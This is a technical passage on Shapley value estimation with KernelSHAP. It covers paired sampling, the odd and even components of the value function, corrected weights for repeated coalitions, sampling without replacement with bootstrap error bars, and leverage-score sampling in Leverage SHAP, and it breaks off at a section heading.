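Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling, in which KernelSHAP evaluates each coalition S it draws along with its complement, the set of all features outside S. With six features, for example, drawing {1, 2} means also evaluating {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the 62 coalitions between the empty and the full one form 31 pairs. A budget of m coalition evaluations covers m/2 pairs. Pairing is the default in the R package shapr, according to *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*.

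### Two estimates with opposite errors

In the three-feature game, the Shapley values are (10, 7, 1) and the total is 18. The coalition {1} has the value 6, which gives an estimate of 6 for feature 1. Its complement {2, 3} has the value 3, which gives an estimate of 18 − 3 = 15. The average of the two estimates is 10.5, which is much closer to the true value of 10 than either estimate.

The two estimates differ in how they treat interactions. Features 1 and 2 together produce a surplus of 6, and all three features together produce a further 3. The first estimate for feature 1 includes neither surplus, and the second includes both in full. Their average is 6 + 3 + 1.5, which is feature 1's own effect of 6 plus half of each surplus. Half is the correct share of a two-way surplus, but the correct share of a three-way surplus is a third, which here is 1 instead of 1.5, so the average is 0.5 too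 high.

The pair {2} and {1, 3} gives estimates of 3 and 12 for feature 2, which average 7.5. Given only the pairs for features 1 and 2, KernelSHAP returns their averages and assigns the rest of the total to feature 3, so the estimate is (10.5, 7.5, 0). The third pair, {3} and {1, 2}, gives an average of 1.5 for feature 3. The three averages sum to 19.5, which exceeds the total by 1.5, so the efficiency constraint lowers each by 0.5. The resulting values are exact because the regression now includes every coalition.

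Changing v({1, 2, 3}) from 18 to 15 removes the three-way interaction, and the Shapley values become (9, 6, 0). The first pair gives estimates of 6 and 12 for feature 1, which average to 9. The second gives 3 and 9 for feature 2, which average to 6. This leaves 0 for feature 3, so two pairs are now enough for an exact answer.

Pairing raises the minimum number of evaluations needed. The coefficients must sum to Δ, so the sum for S determines the sum for its complement, and a pair constrains the coefficients no more than a single coalition does. A unique solution therefore requires at least n − 1 pairs. With 30 features, that is 58 evaluations, compared with 29 without pairing.

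### What the variance theorems prove

Covert and Lee analysed pairing for unbiased KernelSHAP. They compared the covariance matrices of its estimates with and without pairing, at the same number of evaluations m. The matrix without pairing minus the matrix with pairing is

(1/m) · C · G · C, where G = −Cov( Z·v(Z), (**1** − Z)·v(**1** − Z) )

The coalition vector Z and the matrix C are as in the previous section, and **1** − Z is the complement of Z. If G has no negative eigenvalues, pairing cannot increase the variance of any feature's estimate. Some games violate this condition.

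Every game satisfies a weaker condition, that the diagonal entries of G are never negative. Covert and Lee take this to mean that pairing lowers the variance of each Shapley value estimate. That doesn't follow, because the diagonal of G concerns the vector b̃, and each Shapley estimate depends on all of b̃'s entries.

Pairing can make the estimates worse. Suppose the model takes a majority vote of three features, so its output is 1 if at least two are present and −1 otherwise. From the single draw {1}, unbiased KernelSHAP estimates (−4/3, 5/3, 5/3). The complement {2, 3} gives the same estimate, so evaluating it adds no information. For the same number of evaluations, pairing therefore doubles the variance of every feature's estimate compared with independent draws.

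Mayer and Wüthrich extended the theory to the original KernelSHAP. They proved that the paired estimates also approach a normal distribution, and that their limiting covariance matrix is never larger than the unpaired one. But they compared n single draws with n pairs, which require twice as many evaluations, so their result doesn't settle whether pairing improves the estimates for the same number of evaluations.

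Their two covariance matrices do allow a fair comparison. Let e(S) again be the error of the exact additive fit at S, and write S′ for the complement of S. With m evaluations, the expected squared error of KernelSHAP is approximately

- without pairing: (1/m) · 2H · Σ over sizes s of (average of e(S)² at size s),
- with pairing: (2/m) · 2H · Σ over sizes s of (average of ((e(S) − e(S′))/2)² at size s).

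The second formula has a factor of 2 because m evaluations form only m/2 pairs. In the three-feature game, the errors are −4 for {1} and −5 for {2, 3}, so half their difference is 0.5. The other two pairs also give 0.5. The expected squared error falls from 87/m to 3/m, so the same accuracy takes 1/29 as many evaluations.

Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for games like the modified one, where v has no interactions among three or more features. It returns the Shapley values as soon as the regression has a unique solution. With 30 features, 58 well-chosen evaluations are enough, in addition to the empty and full coalitions.

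The condition applies to the whole game, not just to the feature of interest. In one example, features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while the other three features have higher-order interactions. With 100 pairs, KernelSHAP estimated feature 1's Shapley value as −0.8593, but the true value is −0.8153. Averaging marginal contributions over one order of arrival and its reverse gives the exact Shapley values of features 1 and 2, because features that don't interact with them cancel out of their marginal contributions.

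### Two-way interactions without fitting them

Real models usually have some higher-order interactions, so exactness for two-way games cannot by itself explain why pairing works on them. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves a more general result about a regression that adds a coefficient for every pair of features, so that it can fit two-way interactions directly. This regression estimates a feature's Shapley value as the feature's own coefficient plus half of each interaction coefficient that involves it. When KernelSHAP and this regression use the same paired sample, their Shapley value estimates are identical.

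Pairing helps because it divides each two-way interaction exactly as Shapley values do. In the average of the two estimates, S gets all of the interaction if it contains both features, half if it contains one, and none if it contains neither. The worked example showed the half shares. An additive function can therefore account for every two-way interaction in a paired sample.

The equivalence holds only if the larger regression has a unique solution. With 30 features, that regression has 465 coefficients, so a unique solution requires hundreds of evaluations. Paired KernelSHAP fits only 30 coefficients and can run on a much smaller sample. Fitting the interactions explicitly helps only without pairing. In the experiments, the error curves of the two paired methods coincided.

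Fumagalli, Witter and Musco also found that a paired regression with interactions of up to three features gave the same estimates as one with interactions of up to four. They conjectured that adding the next even order of interaction never changes the estimates, but their proof for two-way interactions did not extend to higher orders.

### The odd and even components of v

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved the conjecture by splitting the value function into two parts:

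- the odd component, (v(S) − v(S′))/2, which changes sign when S is replaced by its complement,
- the even component, (v(S) + v(S′))/2, which stays the same.

For the three-feature game, they are as follows.

| S | Complement S′ | v(S) | v(S′) | Odd component at S | Even component at S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | {2, 3} | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| {2} | {1, 3} | 3 | 6 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| {3} | {1, 2} | 0 | 15 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
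| {1, 2, 3} | ∅ | 18 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The Shapley values depend only on the odd component. In Shapley's formula for feature i, the coefficients of v(S) and v(S′) have the same size and opposite signs. The formula therefore becomes

φᵢ = Σ over all S that contain i of ( (s − 1)!(n − s)! / n! ) · ( v(S) − v(S′) )

A feature's Shapley value is a weighted sum of the differences v(S) − v(S′) over the coalitions S that contain it, so anything that raises v(S) and v(S′) equally cancels out. For feature 1, the weighted differences are 3/3 for {1}, 15/6 for {1, 2}, 3/6 for {1, 3} and 18/3 for the full coalition, which sum to its Shapley value of 10.

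Ordinary KernelSHAP still has to fit both the odd and even components. Its error at a sampled coalition is the sum of an odd part and an even part, so the squared error includes a cross term equal to twice their product. This term has the opposite sign at the complement, so it cancels if the sample contains both coalitions. Otherwise it remains, and the regression shifts its coefficients to reduce an even error that has nothing to do with the Shapley values.

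Pairing splits the regression into separate odd and even problems. The even problem doesn't affect the coefficients, because every additive function that satisfies the constraints has the same constant even component, (v(N) + v(∅))/2. The coefficients therefore depend only on the fit to the odd component. Each pair supplies one target, Δ/2 plus the odd component at S, for the sum of the coefficients in S. For {1}, the target is 9 + 1.5 = 10.5, as in the worked example.

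The proof of the conjecture uses parity functions. For a set of features T, the parity function is 1 if the coalition S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Functions with interactions of up to k features are exactly the weighted sums of parity functions for sets T of up to k members. Replacing S by its complement flips the sign if T has an odd number of members and changes nothing if T has an even number. Raising the order from one to two, or from three to four, therefore adds only even functions, which a paired regression fits separately from the odd ones.

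Mayer and Wüthrich propose a test that checks whether every sufficient set of pairs gives the same estimates. The split also shows that this test detects whether the odd component is additive, which is all that matters for the accuracy of paired KernelSHAP. They suggest that a game that passes has no interactions beyond two features, but it can. For example, a game with four features that is worth 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise has three-way and four-way interactions. It still passes, because a coalition and its complement always have the same value, so every sufficient set of pairs returns the correct Shapley values, which are all zero.

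### Measured gains

Covert and Lee's comparison of sample sizes, described in the previous section, also included paired versions of both estimators. Dividing the number of samples needed without pairing by the number needed with pairing gives the factor by which pairing reduces the sample size.

| Dataset | Saving for KernelSHAP | Saving for unbiased KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12.7 times | 3.0 times |
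| Bank marketing | 7.4 times | 1.9 times |
| German credit | 13.7 times | 41.3 times |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |

Pairing reduces the number of evaluations KernelSHAP needs by a factor of about nine on average. Since the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/m, errors are about a third as large for the same number of evaluations. The reduction is smallest for logistic regression on the breast cancer data.

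The 41-fold saving on German credit probably comes from the high overall level of the output, which inflates the error of unbiased KernelSHAP. Pairing completely removes the error this level adds, because the level is a constant and constants are even functions. The level doesn't affect KernelSHAP's error, so its saving must come from interactions. Even with pairing, the unbiased version needed between 40 and 422 times as many samples as paired KernelSHAP.

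Pairing also helps methods that change other parts of the algorithm. PolySHAP reports that pairing improves Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested their own estimator, which fits selected higher-order interactions, at a budget of 10,000. It was more accurate with pairing on every dataset.

### When pairing does not pay

These gains are not guaranteed. *Adalina* gives exact errors for a family of unbiased estimators that includes unbiased KernelSHAP. For the latter, with m evaluations in both cases, pairing lowers the expected squared error by

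(1/m) · [ 2H · Σ over sizes s of (average of v(S)·v(S′) at size s) + Σ over i of (φᵢ − Δ/n)² ]

The second sum is never negative, so pairing reduces the error whenever the values of complementary coalitions have a positive average product. It also reduces the error when that average is slightly negative, as long as the second sum outweighs it. If v is a probability, no product is negative, so pairing cannot increase the error. If v is on the log-odds scale, coalitions with few features may have negative values while their complements have positive ones, and pairing can then increase the error.

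In the three-feature game, pairing lowers the error of unbiased KernelSHAP from 273/m to 159/m. But part of this reduction comes from removing the average level of the output, which is possible without pairing. The six coalitions other than the empty and full ones have an average value of 5.5. Subtracting 5.5 from every value lowers the unpaired error to 91.5/m, while the paired error stays at 159/m. Pairing then gives the larger error, although in practice one would have to estimate the constant.

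For the original KernelSHAP, the two approximate formulas above give a similar condition, with the errors e(S) in place of the values. To a first approximation, pairing helps if e(S)·e(S′) is positive on average over coalition sizes. When this product is positive, the additive fit is too high for both coalitions or too low for both, so the two estimates from the pair err in opposite directions. Two-way interactions always have this effect, because they contribute equally to e(S) and e(S′).

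The benefit is smaller for higher-order interactions. If the output is nonzero only when all features are present, pairing reduces the squared error by a factor of 5 with three features, 2.4 with ten, and close to 2 with many more. In the majority vote, {1} and {2, 3} both give an estimate of 0 for feature 1, whose Shapley value is 2/3. Both estimates are too low, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error, and pairing doubles KernelSHAP's squared error too.

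Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which pairing removes the even part of the error but leaves m/2 paired observations instead of m independent ones. Pairing helps when the even part is larger than the odd part, which appears to be common, since it helped on all four of Covert and Lee's datasets.

After a paired run, users can check whether pairing reduced the error for their own model, without further model calls. For each drawn pair, they multiply the fitted regression's errors on the two coalitions and weight the product by s(n − s), which compensates for how often KernelSHAP draws each coalition size. A positive average of these weighted products indicates that pairing helped. The check is reliable only if the number of pairs is much larger than n, because a regression with few pairs fits the odd component too closely and makes pairing look better than it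 is.

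## How should repeated coalitions and sampling weights be handled?

KernelSHAP draws coalitions with replacement, so many draws are repeats, mostly of coalitions with one feature present or one missing. Let L be the number of draws and m the number of distinct coalitions among them. With ten features, 1,000 draws yield about 410 distinct coalitions on average, out of 1,022 possible ones, excluding the empty and full coalitions.

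If the budget counts draws, more than half of it goes to repeated coalitions. Olsen and Jullum (2024) avoid this in *Improving the Sampling Strategy in KernelSHAP*, an earlier version of their paper on weighting. They draw until they have m distinct coalitions and evaluate each one only once, but the repeats still affect the regression weights.

### Noise from counting draws

In Covert and Lee's formulation, a coalition's weight in the regression is the number of times it was sampled. These counts depend partly on chance, and this random variation is unrelated to the model.

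Suppose seven draws from the three-feature game give {1} twice and each of the other five coalitions once. KernelSHAP now has every value of the game and would return the Shapley values (10, 7, 1) if it weighted the six coalitions equally, but with {1} counted twice it returns (9, 7.5, 1.5). This sampling noise matters only to the extent that an additive model fits the game poorly, since KernelSHAP is exact for additive games whatever the counts.

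The counts remain noisy even when the sample contains every coalition. With ten features and paired sampling, it takes roughly 20,000 draws to get all 1,022 coalitions. By then, each coalition of five features has come up about six times on average, but some have come up only once or twice and others more than ten times. All 252 coalitions of this size should have equal weights because they have the same Shapley kernel. With 20 features, Olsen and Jullum needed 80.7 million draws on average to get all of the roughly one million coalitions. Musco and Witter point out that sampling with replacement can give inaccurate estimates even with more than 2ⁿ draws, although 2ⁿ evaluations are enough for an exact answer.

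### Averaged and corrected weights

Olsen and Jullum's simplest remedy is to average the counts within each coalition size. Every sampled coalition of size s gets the weight

w(S) = (number of draws of size s) / (number of distinct coalitions of size s among them)

With paired sampling, sizes s and n − s also share the same weight. The Rao–Blackwell theorem suggests why averaging helps. Given which coalitions were sampled and how many draws fell on each size, all sampled coalitions of one size have the same expected count, which is the average count for that size. By the theorem, replacing the counts with this conditional expectation cannot increase the variance of a sum such as b̂ᵢ. To a first approximation, KernelSHAP's error is also a sum of this kind, with e(S) in place of v(S). A full proof for the Shapley estimates is still missing, and Olsen and Jullum list it as future work.

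It may seem simpler to give each distinct coalition its exact kernel weight. This works badly, because the sample contains nearly all of the smallest and largest coalitions but only a fraction of those in the middle, which then have too little combined weight. The remedy is to divide by the probability of being in the sample. Let p be the probability of drawing coalition S in a single draw, which is its kernel weight divided by the sum of all the kernel weights. The corrected weight is

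w(S) = p / (1 − (1 − p)ᴸ)

or, with paired sampling, where L draws form L/2 pairs,

w(S) = 2p / (1 − (1 − 2p)^(L/2))

The denominator is the probability that S comes up at least once. Multiplying the first formula by L gives the expected count of S, given that S comes up at least once. The numbers below are for ten features and 1,000 draws in 500 pairs.

| Coalition size | Expected count (L·p) | Chance of being in the sample | Corrected weight, times L |
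|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 19.6 | 100% | 19.6 |
| 2 or 8 | 2.45 | 91% | 2.68 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.70 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.35 | 30% | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 24% | 1.15 |

Without the correction, the sampled coalitions of size five would together have only about a quarter of the weight they should. Corrected weights are all close to 1 for coalitions that rarely come up more than once, while coalitions that are almost certain to be sampled keep their kernel weights.

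An experiment by Olsen and Jullum shows how much the correction matters. They fixed a sample of coalitions and continued drawing from it. The averaged counts became better estimates of the kernel weights, but the estimated Shapley values became worse.

The corrected weights still depend slightly on chance, because the number of draws, L, needed to get m distinct coalitions varies. Olsen and Jullum therefore also tested a version that replaces L with its expected value. This makes the weights a fixed function of n and m, so only the choice of coalitions is random. Calculating the expected value is a form of the coupon collector's problem, the problem of finding how many random draws it takes to complete a collection. The exact formula took 19 hours to compute for ten features, so for more features they averaged 1,000 simulated values of L.

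As m approaches 2ⁿ, the number of draws grows quickly, every coalition's chance of being sampled approaches 100%, and the corrected weights approach the kernel weights. A small error remains even when the sample contains every coalition. With ten features, for example, the formula makes the weight of a coalition of five about 0.3% too high relative to that of a coalition of one. An implementation can remove this error by switching to the kernel weights once it has all the coalitions.

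### The savings in coalition evaluations

Olsen and Jullum compared the weights in three experiments, all small enough to compute the Shapley values from all 2ⁿ coalitions:

- a boosted-tree model with ten features, fitted to simulated data with interactions of up to four features (1,000 predictions, 500 repetitions),
- a linear model with 20 features, also on simulated data (250 predictions, 150 repetitions),
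- a random forest that predicts the quality of red wines from 11 chemical measurements (99 predictions, 500 repetitions).

In the simulated data, the correlation between related features ranged from 0 to 0.9. Olsen and Jullum computed every v(S) once and reused it, so the methods differed only in their coalitions and weights. They measured the mean absolute error of the estimated Shapley values.

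Paired sampling with corrected weights needed 50–95% fewer coalitions than unpaired sampling with counts as weights to reach the same accuracy. Much of that saving comes from pairing. The reduction was 25–50% relative to paired sampling that used counts. This second comparison is the better measure of what the corrected weights contribute. In the wine experiment, for example, paired sampling with corrected weights needed 625 coalitions to match the accuracy of 1,000 from paired sampling with counts, and 400 to match the lower accuracy of 1,000 from unpaired sampling with counts.

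The saving over unpaired sampling was largest for independent features, while the saving over paired counts was largest for highly correlated ones. The advantage tended to grow with m, as expected if repeats cause the problem. In the wine experiment, corrected weights reached an error of 0.001 with about 1,600 of the 2,048 coalitions, while counts never reached that error, with or without pairing.

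Averaged, corrected and fully deterministic weights differed too little in accuracy to matter in practice, although on average the deterministic weights did slightly better than the others and the averaged weights slightly worse. Olsen and Jullum recommend the corrected weights with the observed L, which are the simplest to compute without simulation.

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe the same correction as part of the R package *shapr*. They state that it needs only 5–50% of the coalitions that standard KernelSHAP needs, which is equivalent to the 50–95% reduction. The abstract of Olsen and Jullum's published version (October 2025) instead gives a reduction of 5–50%, probably because the comparison is with stronger methods, such as the SHAP library's, which already enumerates the most frequently repeated coalitions.

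These savings may not carry over to ordinary KernelSHAP, for two reasons. First, the experiments used conditional expectations for v(S), whereas most KernelSHAP software uses marginal ones. The weights are valid for both, but the size of the saving depends on how well an additive function fits v. Second, the experiments had at most 20 features. With 30 features and about 2,100 draws, each of the 60 coalitions with one feature present or one missing comes up about nine times on average, while nearly all coalitions with at least three features present and three missing come up at most once. Most of the noise in the counts comes from those 60 coalitions, which the SHAP library enumerates anyway.

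### Filling one coalition size at a time

In 2023, Kelodjou and colleagues proposed ST-SHAP, a different way to reduce the variation between runs. It includes all coalitions of size 1 and n − 1, then all of size 2 and n − 2, and continues as long as the budget covers a whole pair of sizes. It uses any remaining budget for random coalitions from the next pair only.

With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, ST-SHAP includes all 1,150 coalitions of sizes 1 to 3 and 12 to 14, then draws the remaining 50 at random from the 2,730 coalitions of size 4 or 11. The SHAP library instead spreads 960 random draws over sizes 3 to 12. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP makes no random draws, so every run returns the same result.

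Kelodjou and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. They explained ten predictions from each dataset 20 times, selecting four features each time. They then divided the number of features that all 20 runs selected by the number that at least one run selected. For ST-SHAP, this ratio was 1 whenever the budget exactly filled a pair of sizes, because the procedure then has no randomness.

Results can be identical in every run and still be wrong. In the example with 15 features, ST-SHAP never evaluates coalitions of size 5 to 10, which have 26% of the total kernel weight. Reweighting cannot fully correct for coalitions that can never be sampled.

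The smallest version uses only sizes 1 and n − 1, so it needs 2n evaluations. It gives each feature the average of its effect when added to the empty coalition and its effect when removed from the full one. It then adds the same correction to every feature so that the values sum to the correct total. Like any sufficient set of pairs, this is exact for games without interactions among three or more features. But suppose a model with ten features outputs 1 if four particular features are all present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 0.25 for each of those four and 0 for the other six. ST-SHAP returns 0.4 for each of the four and −0.1 for each of the six unused features.

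Kelodjou and colleagues compared this version with exact values on five datasets, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for attributions no better than an equal split. The average was at least 0.95 for every model on the Boston housing and movie data. It was 0.41 (median 0.69) for a neural network on census income, 0.02 (median 0.21) for a random forest on credit card defaults and −0.07 (median 0.51) for a support vector machine on dry beans. A few bad cases can pull an average down, and the credit card average covers only ten predictions, but all three medians were also well below 1.

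They also found that ST-SHAP's additive function fitted the model's outputs about as well as KernelSHAP's. This is weak evidence of accuracy because they measured the fit on the same coalitions they used for the regression, and a good fit there does not show that the coefficients are close to the Shapley values.

Olsen and Jullum tested the same selection order with several kinds of weights. With deterministic corrected weights, it was among the best methods for the boosted trees and the best for the wine data above about 750 coalitions. But for the linear model with correlated features, it was clearly worse than random sampling until m reached about 650,000. They saw no way to tell in advance where it would do well.

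One variant used m in place of L in the correction. Its error rose sharply once it included all coalitions up to size 3 and their complements, because its weights do not approach the kernel as m approaches 2ⁿ. With kernel weights, adding coalitions size by size gives the exact Shapley values once every size is complete.

### Sampling without replacement

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (January 2026) avoids repeated coalitions without leaving out the middle sizes. It first fixes how many coalitions to take from each size. If coalitions were drawn one at a time, each with probability proportional to its kernel weight among those not yet drawn, the number from each size would follow Wallenius' noncentral hypergeometric distribution. The procedure uses the expected numbers from this distribution, rounded. Within each size, it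 draws that many coalitions at random without replacement, along with their complements.

If the sample contains m(s) of the C(n, s) coalitions of size s, each has a probability of m(s)/C(n, s) of being included. Dividing the kernel by this probability gives

w(S) = k(s) · C(n, s) / m(s)

Each coalition size then has the same total weight as in the full regression, and only the choice of coalitions within each size is random. As m approaches 2ⁿ, every inclusion probability becomes 1 and the estimate becomes exact, without millions of extra draws to find the last few coalitions. Musco and Witter's Leverage SHAP also samples without replacement, but with different probabilities.

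The 2026 procedure is similar to Olsen and Jullum's. Drawing with replacement and ignoring repeats produces the same kinds of samples as drawing one at a time without replacement, and both methods divide the kernel by a coalition's chance of being in the sample. For ten features and about 410 coalitions, the 2026 procedure takes about 62 coalitions of five and gives each a weight of 1.14 on the scale of the table above, compared with 1.15 in Olsen and Jullum's. The main difference is that the 2026 procedure fixes the number of coalitions drawn from each size.

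As expected, the two performed about equally well. The tests used a linear model of life expectancy, once with 5 features and 14 coalitions and once with 16 features and 400 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. Over 300 runs, the estimates varied about as much as those from shapr. The comparison measured only this variation, not the distance from the exact Shapley values.

### Error bars for a finite set of coalitions

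The 2026 paper also adapts the bootstrap to a finite set of coalitions, using ideas from survey statistics, where a sample can cover much of a finite population.

In the paper's new method, the Symmetric bootstrap, each sampled coalition appears zero, one or two times in a resample. If the sample contains a fraction f of the coalitions of some size, the probabilities are

- (1 − f)/2 for zero times,
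- f for once,
- (1 − f)/2 for twice.

Each sampled coalition appears once per resample on average, with variance 1 − f, where f is the fraction of coalitions in the sample. For example, if 20 of 40 coalitions are in the sample, each resample leaves out five of them, uses ten once and uses five twice. If all 40 are in the sample, every resample is identical and the estimated variance is zero. Each resample requires refitting the regression but no new model evaluations.

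The paper compares this with the Doubled half bootstrap, which Antal and Tillé introduced in 2014. It keeps each sampled coalition once with probability f, then uses a random half of the rest twice. With five features, its standard deviations were poor. On average, 50 of its 300 resamples gave a regression without a unique solution, compared with about 16 for the Symmetric bootstrap. The Symmetric bootstrap's standard deviations were much better, though somewhat too small for some features. Those from shapr's ordinary bootstrap were sometimes slightly too large.

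With 16 features, the two finite-population methods gave nearly identical standard deviations, close to the actual variation between runs. Shapr's bootstrap gave standard deviations that were too small for most features. The paper does not identify the cause. Ignoring the finite number of coalitions cannot explain it, because that makes standard deviations too large.

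## Which coalitions should be sampled?

KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel, but other probabilities also work if the regression weights correct for them. Musco and Witter call sampling by the kernel a heuristic. Coalitions with large weights contribute more to the sum of squared errors, so sampling them more often should reduce the variance. Their method, Leverage SHAP, keeps the regression but bases the sampling probabilities on leverage scores.

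### Leverage scores

Leverage scores are useful when a regression's inputs are easy to obtain but its targets are hard to obtain. Suppose we know a matrix A with one row for each possible observation, but must run an experiment to get each target. We want to run few experiments and still get nearly the best possible fit. KernelSHAP has the same problem, because its rows are coalitions and getting each target requires evaluating a coalition.

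The leverage score of a row a is

ℓ = aᵀ (AᵀA)⁻¹ a

A row's leverage score is the amount by which its fitted value rises when its target rises by 1. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is high for rows unlike the others. The scores of all rows sum to the number of coefficients. *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* (Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent definition, in which the leverage score is the largest share of the sum of squared fitted values Ax that the row can account for under any choice of coefficients x.

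For example, suppose a regression has 100 rows and two coefficients, and 99 rows involve only the first coefficient while one row involves only the second. The last row has a leverage score of 1, because no other row has information about the second coefficient, and each of the others has a score of 1/99. A uniform sample of ten rows misses the last row 90% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the leverage scores gives each draw a 50% chance of picking it, so ten draws almost never miss it.

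The scores depend only on A. *Improved Leverage Score Sampling for Constrained Active Linear Regression* (Gajjar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can therefore choose all the rows before seeing any target and request the targets in parallel. In KernelSHAP, the model can then process all the masked inputs in one batch.

The rows also have to be chosen at random. If a fixed rule selected them, all the error of the best fit could fall on exactly those rows, and the sampled targets would not show this. If rows are sampled at random with probabilities proportional to their leverage, a regression with d coefficients needs on the order of d·log d + d/ε targets to bring the squared error within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum. This holds for any targets, even those that a linear function fits badly.

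### The leverage score of a coalition

Musco and Witter apply leverage score sampling to the Shapley regression, whose matrix has 2ⁿ − 2 rows. Computing the leverage scores numerically would take exponential time, so the method requires a formula for them.

The efficiency constraint has to go first, because leverage scores are for unconstrained regressions. Write each coefficient as an equal share plus a deviation, βᵢ = Δ/n + xᵢ. The constraint now says only that the deviations sum to zero. To enforce this automatically, subtract the average from each row. If z is the vector of zeros and ones for coalition S, and **1** is the vector of ones, the row and target for S become

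- row: √k(s) · ( z − (s/n)·**1** ),
- target: √k(s) · ( v(S) − v(∅) − sΔ/n ).

Adding a constant to every xᵢ no longer changes any fitted value, so the constraint has disappeared from the problem.

The Gram matrix of the original regression was ((n − 1)/n)·I + c·J. Subtracting the averages removes the constant part and leaves

AᵀA = ((n − 1)/n) · ( I − J/n )

On vectors that sum to zero, this matrix just multiplies by (n − 1)/n, so its inverse there multiplies by n/(n − 1). The leverage score of S is therefore n/(n − 1) times the squared length of its row. The squared length of z − (s/n)·**1** is s(n − s)/n, which gives

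ℓ(S) = k(s) · s(n − s)/(n − 1) = 1/C(n, s)

Shapley's formula gives the leverage scores more directly. Raising v(S) by 1 raises the Shapley value of each member of S by (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!. The fitted value at S is the sum of its s members' Shapley values, so it rises by s!(n − s)!/n!, or 1/C(n, s), which is the leverage score of S. In the three-feature game, raising v({1, 2}) by 1 raises φ₁ and φ₂ by 1/6 each, so the leverage score of {1, 2} is 1/3.

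The C(n, s) coalitions of one size thus have a combined leverage of 1. The total over all sizes is n − 1, the number of free coefficients. To sample by leverage, one picks a size from 1 to n − 1 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. Shapley's formula also gives every coalition size the same total weight.

The kernel and the leverage score differ by the factor s(n − s), which comes from the length of the row. Sampling by the kernel leaves out this factor, so it draws middle-sized coalitions less often than leverage sampling does. With ten features, leverage sampling draws each size with probability 11.1%, while KernelSHAP draws size 1 with probability 19.6% and size 5 with probability 7.1%. With 100 features, sizes 1 and 99 together make up almost 20% of KernelSHAP's draws, compared with 2% under leverage sampling. With three features, the two distributions are the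 same.

No closed form is known for the scores in regressions that also fit interactions between features. Fumagalli and colleagues found that the scores in PolySHAP's larger regressions differ little from 1/C(n, s), and recommend using 1/C(n, s) there too.

### Where the new probabilities help

The first-order error formula for KernelSHAP extends to any distribution over coalition sizes. Let p(s) be the probability of drawing size s, and let e(S) again be the error of the exact additive fit at S. With m independent draws, the expected squared error is approximately

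(1/m) · Σ over sizes s of [ n / (s(n − s)·p(s)) ] · (average of e(S)² at size s)

The factor in square brackets determines how much the errors at each size matter. For ten features, it has these values:

| Coalition size | Chance under KernelSHAP | Chance under leverage sampling | Factor under KernelSHAP | Factor under leverage sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 19.6% | 11.1% | 5.66 | 10.00 |
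| 2 or 8 | 11.0% | 11.1% | 5.66 | 5.63 |
| 3 or 7 | 8.4% | 11.1% | 5.66 | 4.29 |
| 4 or 6 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 5.66 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 11.1% | 5.66 | 3.60 |

The two columns of factors have the same sum over all nine sizes, so the two distributions are equally accurate if the additive fit is equally bad at every size. Leverage sampling is better when the fit's errors are largest in the middle, and KernelSHAP's own distribution is better when they are largest near the empty and full coalitions.

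Errors are more common at the middle coalition sizes, because the additive function has to match v exactly at the empty and full coalitions but can differ from it in between. In a model with a single interaction between two features, for example, the additive fit is wrong only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two, and the share of such coalitions is largest at the middle sizes. For this model, the formula predicts that leverage sampling reduces the squared error by 13% with ten features and by 43% with 100.

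Liu and colleagues compare the distributions by their maximum leverage, the largest ratio of ℓ(S) to the probability of drawing S. It measures how strongly a single draw can affect the fit after reweighting. Under leverage sampling, the ratio is n − 1 for every coalition. Under KernelSHAP, it varies with coalition size, and its maximum is of the order of n·log n. With 100 features, the maximum is about 259 under KernelSHAP and 99 under leverage sampling. The smaller maximum reduces the number of evaluations their bound requires for the first-order formula to be reliable from the order of n·log⁴n to n·log²n.

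For unbiased KernelSHAP, *Adalina* finds no such advantage and proves error bounds of the same order for both distributions. This fits the formula, because that estimator's error depends on v(S)² instead of e(S)², and a model's output isn't necessarily larger for middle-sized coalitions.

Leverage sampling isn't optimal for every game either. If the additive fit is equally bad at every coalition size, the best size probabilities are proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)), halfway between the two distributions on a logarithmic scale. Compared with leverage sampling, they would reduce the squared error by about 4% with ten features and 21% with 100. The ideal distribution for a particular model depends on the fit's errors, which are unknown before sampling.

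### The Leverage SHAP algorithm

Leverage SHAP combines the new probabilities with paired sampling and avoids repeated coalitions. Given a budget of m evaluations, it works as follows:

1. Evaluate v(∅) and v(N), which leaves m − 2 evaluations.
2. Find the number c for which the sum of min(C(n, s), 2c) over all sizes from 1 to n − 1 equals m − 2. This is the expected number of coalitions from each size, capped at the number that exist.
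3. Include each coalition, together with its complement, with probability min(1, 2c/C(n, s)), independently of all other pairs.
4. Evaluate v on the selected coalitions and give each one the weight k(s) divided by its probability of inclusion.
5. Fit the deviations xᵢ by weighted least squares, then add Δ/n to each.

Going through every pair in step 3 would again take exponential time, so the algorithm draws the number of pairs of each size from a binomial distribution, then picks that many coalitions of that size at random without repeats. When n is even, a coalition with exactly half the features has a complement of the same size, so the algorithm could select the same pair twice. To prevent this, it considers only the coalitions of that size that contain the last feature.

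With ten features and m = 102, the cap applies to sizes 1 and 9, so the algorithm includes all 20 coalitions of those sizes and about 11 from each of the other seven. In the earlier example with a budget of 100, the SHAP library enumerates the same 20. About 15 of its random draws have two features and about 9 have five. At this scale, the two methods choose similar coalitions.

As with the other methods that sample without replacement, the estimates become exact as m approaches 2ⁿ.

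### The guarantee

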